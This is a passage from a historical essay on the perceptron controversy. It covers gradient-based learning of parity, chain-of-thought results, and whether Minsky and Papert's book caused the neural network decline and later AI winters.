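There was already some evidence against it. In 1986 Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units and roughly 18,000 weights, to pronounce English text. According to Olazaran, it reached 95 percent accuracy on its 1,024 training words and 78 percent on further text from the same speaker. NETtalk was not as good as DECtalk, a commercial program with hand-written rules, but it worked on words outside its training set, an ability the parity experiments could not test.

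Since then, training by backpropagation has scaled to networks with hundreds of billions of weights, which translate between languages and write computer programs. The conjecture failed as a prediction about useful work. It could be rescued by assuming that all these problems are of low order in some sense yet to be defined, but then it would no longer predict anything. The conjecture did much better on parity, for which "low order" has an exact meaning.

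### Parity at larger sizes

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah analyzed a harder version of the problem in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). The correct output is the parity of some subset of n inputs, and the network has to learn from examples which subset it is. A network with one modestly sized hidden layer can represent any of these functions.

The trouble is that the gradient contains almost no information about the right subset. Write inputs and outputs as +1 and −1, so that a parity is the product of the inputs in the subset. For squared error, the only part of a weight's gradient that depends on the subset is the average, over all inputs, of

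parity × g,

where g is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Mathematically, the 2ⁿ parities are like 2ⁿ directions at right angles to each other, and g is a single arrow in that space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of its components along all 2ⁿ directions add up to the average of g². The average squared component is therefore smaller than that by a factor of 2ⁿ.

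With 30 inputs, the useful part of the gradient is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of g. Detecting it above the random variation between examples takes roughly a billion examples per step. With 100 inputs, the fraction is about one in 10¹⁵, and ordinary rounding errors can hide it. Adding layers doesn't help, because the argument holds for any network. In the experiments, training slowed as the number of inputs grew, and at around 30 inputs the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable time.

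When a network has to learn the parity of an unknown subset of n inputs, the error surface is almost flat nearly everywhere once n is large. This is much closer to what Minsky and Papert feared than a local minimum is. The problem does not show up in small cases because the useful signal is still large when n is 4 or 8. The difficulty comes from gradient descent rather than from parity itself. If the examples contain no errors, each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, and a computer can usually solve for the subset after slightly more than n examples. Because the argument assumes that the subset is unknown, it does not rule out training a network on the parity of all its inputs from starting weights chosen to suit that function.

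Gradient descent can learn the parity of a subset of the inputs if the subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman, Goel and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the parity of k inputs out of n. The number of training steps needed grew like n raised to a power proportional to k. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then jumped, but measurements inside the networks showed steady progress before the jump.

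The parity of k inputs has order k by Minsky and Papert's measure, so in this case the computation needed for training does rise steeply with order. Fifty inputs have 19,600 subsets of three, but about 47 trillion subsets of 20.

Kim and Suzuki (2025) showed a way around this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can produce its output one item at a time and use each item as input for the next, so it can write down partial results. Kim and Suzuki had it combine the relevant inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one bit remained. Each step is an XOR of two bits, a problem of order 2. When the training data included the correct partial results, a single gradient step was enough to learn the task. They also proved that without these intermediate steps, training from noisy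 gradients cannot solve the problem efficiently.

The written steps give the network the memory that a perceptron lacks and make the calculation serial, like that of Minsky and Papert's machine, which reads one point at a time and flips a single bit. The correct partial results also show which inputs matter, information that the gradient lacked. Kim and Suzuki found that training can work without supplying the correct steps at every stage, as long as the network uses additional data to check the steps it generates.

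## Whether the book caused the winter, and what the story is used to argue

By the time *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had quit. Olazaran traced their departure through publications from the 1960s and interviews, most of which took place in late 1989. He spoke to 42 people, including Minsky, Papert, members of both groups and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder.

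### The groups that quit

Bernard Widrow led one of the groups, at Stanford University. He and Marcian Hoff had invented a learning rule for single-layer networks in 1959. Their network, the Madaline, had a trained first layer and a fixed second layer, and they wanted to train both. In 1962 Widrow described a method that changed as few first-layer units as possible to correct the output, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. It worked in experiments with four units but wasn't guaranteed to work. The group never found a general rule, and Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded."

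Meanwhile the single-layer rule was succeeding outside neural networks. It let an antenna reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal, and engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow switched to this kind of work in about 1965. He thought Minsky and Papert's theorems were good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant," because his group had been working with more complicated networks. His point about the theorems is fair, but Minsky and Papert also doubted that anyone would find a good way to train several layers, and Widrow had left the field largely because he couldn't find one.

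The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had built a neural network machine called Minos. Nils Nilsson, one of its members, wrote in a 1965 book that no one knew an efficient way to train all the layers of such a machine. Charles Rosen, another leading member, recalled that money was running out and that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time." In 1966 the group turned to symbolic AI and began work on Shakey, a mobile robot. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

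### Rosenblatt's money

Rosenblatt continued his research. In his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak, and whose hardware filled a large room. But he could not get the money for a project on the scale he wanted.

The Office of Naval Research gave grants of about $40,000 to $50,000 in the 1960s, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Olazaran quotes an estimate that the Defense Department, mainly through ARPA, supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Most of it went to a few centers of symbolic AI, which also had the best computers. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and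 Papert's book appeared.

Marshall Yovits, who handled Rosenblatt's grants at the Office of Naval Research, doubted that more money would have helped. He thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. He also recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War.

Richard O'Brien, who headed the biology division at Cornell University, where Rosenblatt then worked, gave a different account. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. In a tribute that month, O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" until the Mansfield Amendment took effect. The amendment, part of the Pentagon's budget for 1970, limited the Pentagon's research funding to work with direct military relevance. O'Brien was speaking 18 years closer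 to the events than Denicoff, but he was giving a tribute, not a checked account of Rosenblatt's funding. Neither man blamed the book, and their accounts partly fit together if Rosenblatt had several modest sources of money, never won a large ARPA grant, and lost most of what he had after 1969.

### What Minsky and Papert wanted

The book came out too late to explain why Widrow and the SRI group left the field, but Minsky and Papert had been arguing against perceptrons for years. Minsky and Rosenblatt, classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, quarreled at conferences from the late 1950s on, and people in computing remembered the quarrels as a great spectator sport. Minsky also advised the SRI group a couple of times. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business," and Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced the group's decision to change fields.

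Minsky and Papert have both said that money was one of their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" although the work was going nowhere. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and to a feeling that others were wasting funds on misguided applications. He retold the popular story as *Snow White*, with symbolic AI as the jealous sister who wants the fortune of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name) for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill the neural network princess. They return with the heart of a pig, which stands for the book. People took it as proof that neural networks in general were dead, when it had shown something much narrower.

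Papert said that he and Minsky had mostly wanted to know which tasks are easy or hard for a given machine, and he counted more than half the book as "pro-perceptron" findings. He blamed the misreading of the book on a culture in which AI researchers looked for one universal mechanism and wanted a verdict on each candidate. But he conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer perceptrons were the core of the neural network approach.

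Minsky's account of the book's effect changed over time. In 1981, when neural networks were still out of favor, he told the *New Yorker* that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those." The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that in 1988, with the revival under way, he and Papert argued that the work had already slowed by 1969 for lack of new results. The later account suited them better by then, but it also agrees better with what Widrow's and Rosen's groups were doing in the 1960s.

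### The last push

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) concludes that the book was the "last push" in a decline that had become serious by 1965 or 1966. Many people took the book as a verdict on all neural networks, a reading Olazaran calls the "official history". He attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, which gained legitimacy from having no credible rival. For instance, in 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own approach.

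This explains well why the story was useful to symbolic AI. It is harder to show that legitimation, rather than technical failure, decided the outcome. Olazaran's sociological method rules out technical superiority as an explanation from the start, because he treats it as something the controversy decides. But Widrow and Nilsson wanted neural networks to work and couldn't train the layers they needed to.

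Interviews from 1989 are also limited evidence about the 1960s. Widrow said Hoff moved to the chipmaker Intel in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was founded in 1968. Minsky and Papert estimated in their 1969 book that perhaps a hundred groups had worked on perceptrons, but in 1989 Minsky recalled "maybe thousands of projects." By 1989 the neural network revival was at its height, so everyone interviewed knew that the field had recovered. Rosenblatt and his colleague Block, who had reviewed the book, were dead and could not be interviewed.

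The written record supports the main dates. Nilsson made his admission in 1965, and Widrow's group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967. The book's effect after 1969 is much harder to measure. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks through those years and taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, described "political hostility" from Minsky and Papert. Werbos, who applied backpropagation to neural networks in the early 1970s, also met considerable resistance. Neither case shows how many students or grants the field would have had without the book.

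### A different winter

Neural network research was already in decline in the late 1960s, while symbolic AI was well funded. Popular accounts often merge this decline with the later cuts to AI as a whole in the 1970s. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, attributes the first "AI winter" to the perceptron's failure on XOR and a resulting shortage of funds for neural networks.

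The wider cuts had other causes. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. He was especially critical of robotics, and *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) points out that he saw "combinatorial explosion" as AI's central failure. The number of possibilities a program has to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which was mainly a difficulty for symbolic AI. Olazaran notes that Lighthill gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI, and said their success would depend on close ties with psychology and neurobiology. In the United States, ARPA cut its funding for Shakey. Symbolic AI, which had beaten neural networks in the 1960s, therefore suffered its own setback a few years later.

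### Does overclaiming bring winters?

The oldest lesson drawn from the episode is that hype leads to a bust. The 1988 account of the "dry spell" blamed Rosenblatt's overselling and called it a danger "to be avoided at all costs by current researchers." Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes a similar complaint about "excessive hype," but also lists government funding cuts among the causes. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) places today's "technology industry-driven hype cycle" in a long history of booms and busts in neural network research. Guest and Martin think that winters "need not be inevitable" if researchers examine their theories more rigorously.

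Rosenblatt's publicity irritated other scientists, but funding continued after the 1958 headlines, and the perceptron's best years followed. Yovits said that the Office of Naval Research welcomed the coverage because a government agency needs public support.

People made large claims for symbolic AI too. In a 1970 article on Shakey, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years." Minsky denied having said it, and the SRI researchers criticized the article heavily. Yet Rosen told Olazaran that it was "a good article in some ways" because "we got a lot of notoriety from it!" Olazaran had the impression that the article helped the group get funding.

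If both sides were overselling, overselling can't explain why one was rich and the other poor in the late 1960s, though ARPA's later cut to Shakey's funding could count as a second case of hype followed by a bust. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt missed out on the big grants because "he wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications, which would mean Rosenblatt promised too little to the funders with the most money.

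The present boom has had far more publicity than the perceptron did, and as of December 2026 no winter has followed, though one still could. A warning that hype will eventually lead to a bust is very hard to test without a date. In the 1960s, Widrow and the SRI group left the field when their results stopped improving, which would have been a problem for them even without Rosenblatt's publicity.

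### Can critics kill a sound idea?

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* comes close to drawing a second lesson, that influential critics can bury a good idea. According to the paper, Minsky and Papert recognized the potential of multilayer perceptrons but did not pursue them, and the funding drought followed. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) more directly blames the decline on "Minsky and Papert's campaign," after which it says money went to symbolic projects. However, two of the three projects it names as recipients date from 1964.

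Multilayer networks trained by backpropagation eventually succeeded, but nobody had one working in 1965, so the critics could attack only the hope that somebody would find a training method. That hope turned out to be justified, but a funder had no easy way of knowing it. Denicoff recalled how often researchers, some of them presumably right, had told him that they needed "just one more million dollars" and one more year.

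Werbos is a better example for this argument because he had the method and still met resistance. The idea survived anyway, because others arrived at similar methods independently. Researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan kept working on other kinds of neural networks through the 1970s, when the subject was weakest in the United States.

Critics may therefore have delayed the revival, though nobody can say by how many years, and slow computers would also have held it back. The delay was probably longer because so much American funding came from one agency. Minsky's opinion would have mattered less if several funders of similar size had disagreed about perceptrons.

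### Do known limits foretell a stall?

A third use of the story is to look for possible causes of another winter in the known limits of today's methods. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar formalize this by distinguishing three kinds of barrier: what a class of machines can represent, how much computation training takes, and how many examples are needed for reliable results. They say an approach is in a "winter regime" if at least two of these barriers limit it at once, given realistic amounts of data and computing power.

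Perceptrons fit this description quite well, since a single layer was too limited and nobody had an efficient way to train more than one. But Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that their definition is not a historical law and that theorems alone did not cause the winters.

It would also be hard to use for forecasting, because one usually learns whether a barrier binds "under realistic budgets" by trying. One of their examples is a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. It shows that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The theorem still holds, but engineers have since trained vastly larger networks. As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar themselves stress, it concerns the worst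 case, and practical problems are often easier.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (November 2026), makes a looser argument from the history of technology. Steam engines transformed one industry after another for almost 200 years. Around 1900 they stopped being the best answer to new problems, although steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) may reach the same point. He doesn't claim to know when, and he grants that they are now having "tremendous success after success."

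Brooks advises starting work on successors now, because new technologies take decades to mature. The history of neural networks supports this advice, since the people who kept working on them through the 1970s had something to build on in the 1980s. The analogy with steam is weak as a forecast, though. Brooks gives machine learning a history of about 80 years, so if it lasted as long as steam, it would have another century left. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a general stall.

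The story doesn't support the opposite lesson either, that one can ignore anyone who announces a limit because the people who said neural networks couldn't do things were wrong. Nobody ever found weights that let a single layer compute XOR from the raw inputs. Researchers changed the machine instead. Some added hidden units, while others, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes, supplied XOR as an extra input and kept using linear methods. A proved limit leads to a stall only if nobody finds a workable change of this kind. Hawkins described the problem of multilayer training in 1961, and researchers took about 20 years to find a workable solution.

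Minsky and Papert were wrong mainly in their guesses about machines they had not analyzed. Papert recalled that even with simple perceptrons, which he and Minsky knew extremely well, it sometimes took years to prove an intuition or discover that it was "seriously flawed."
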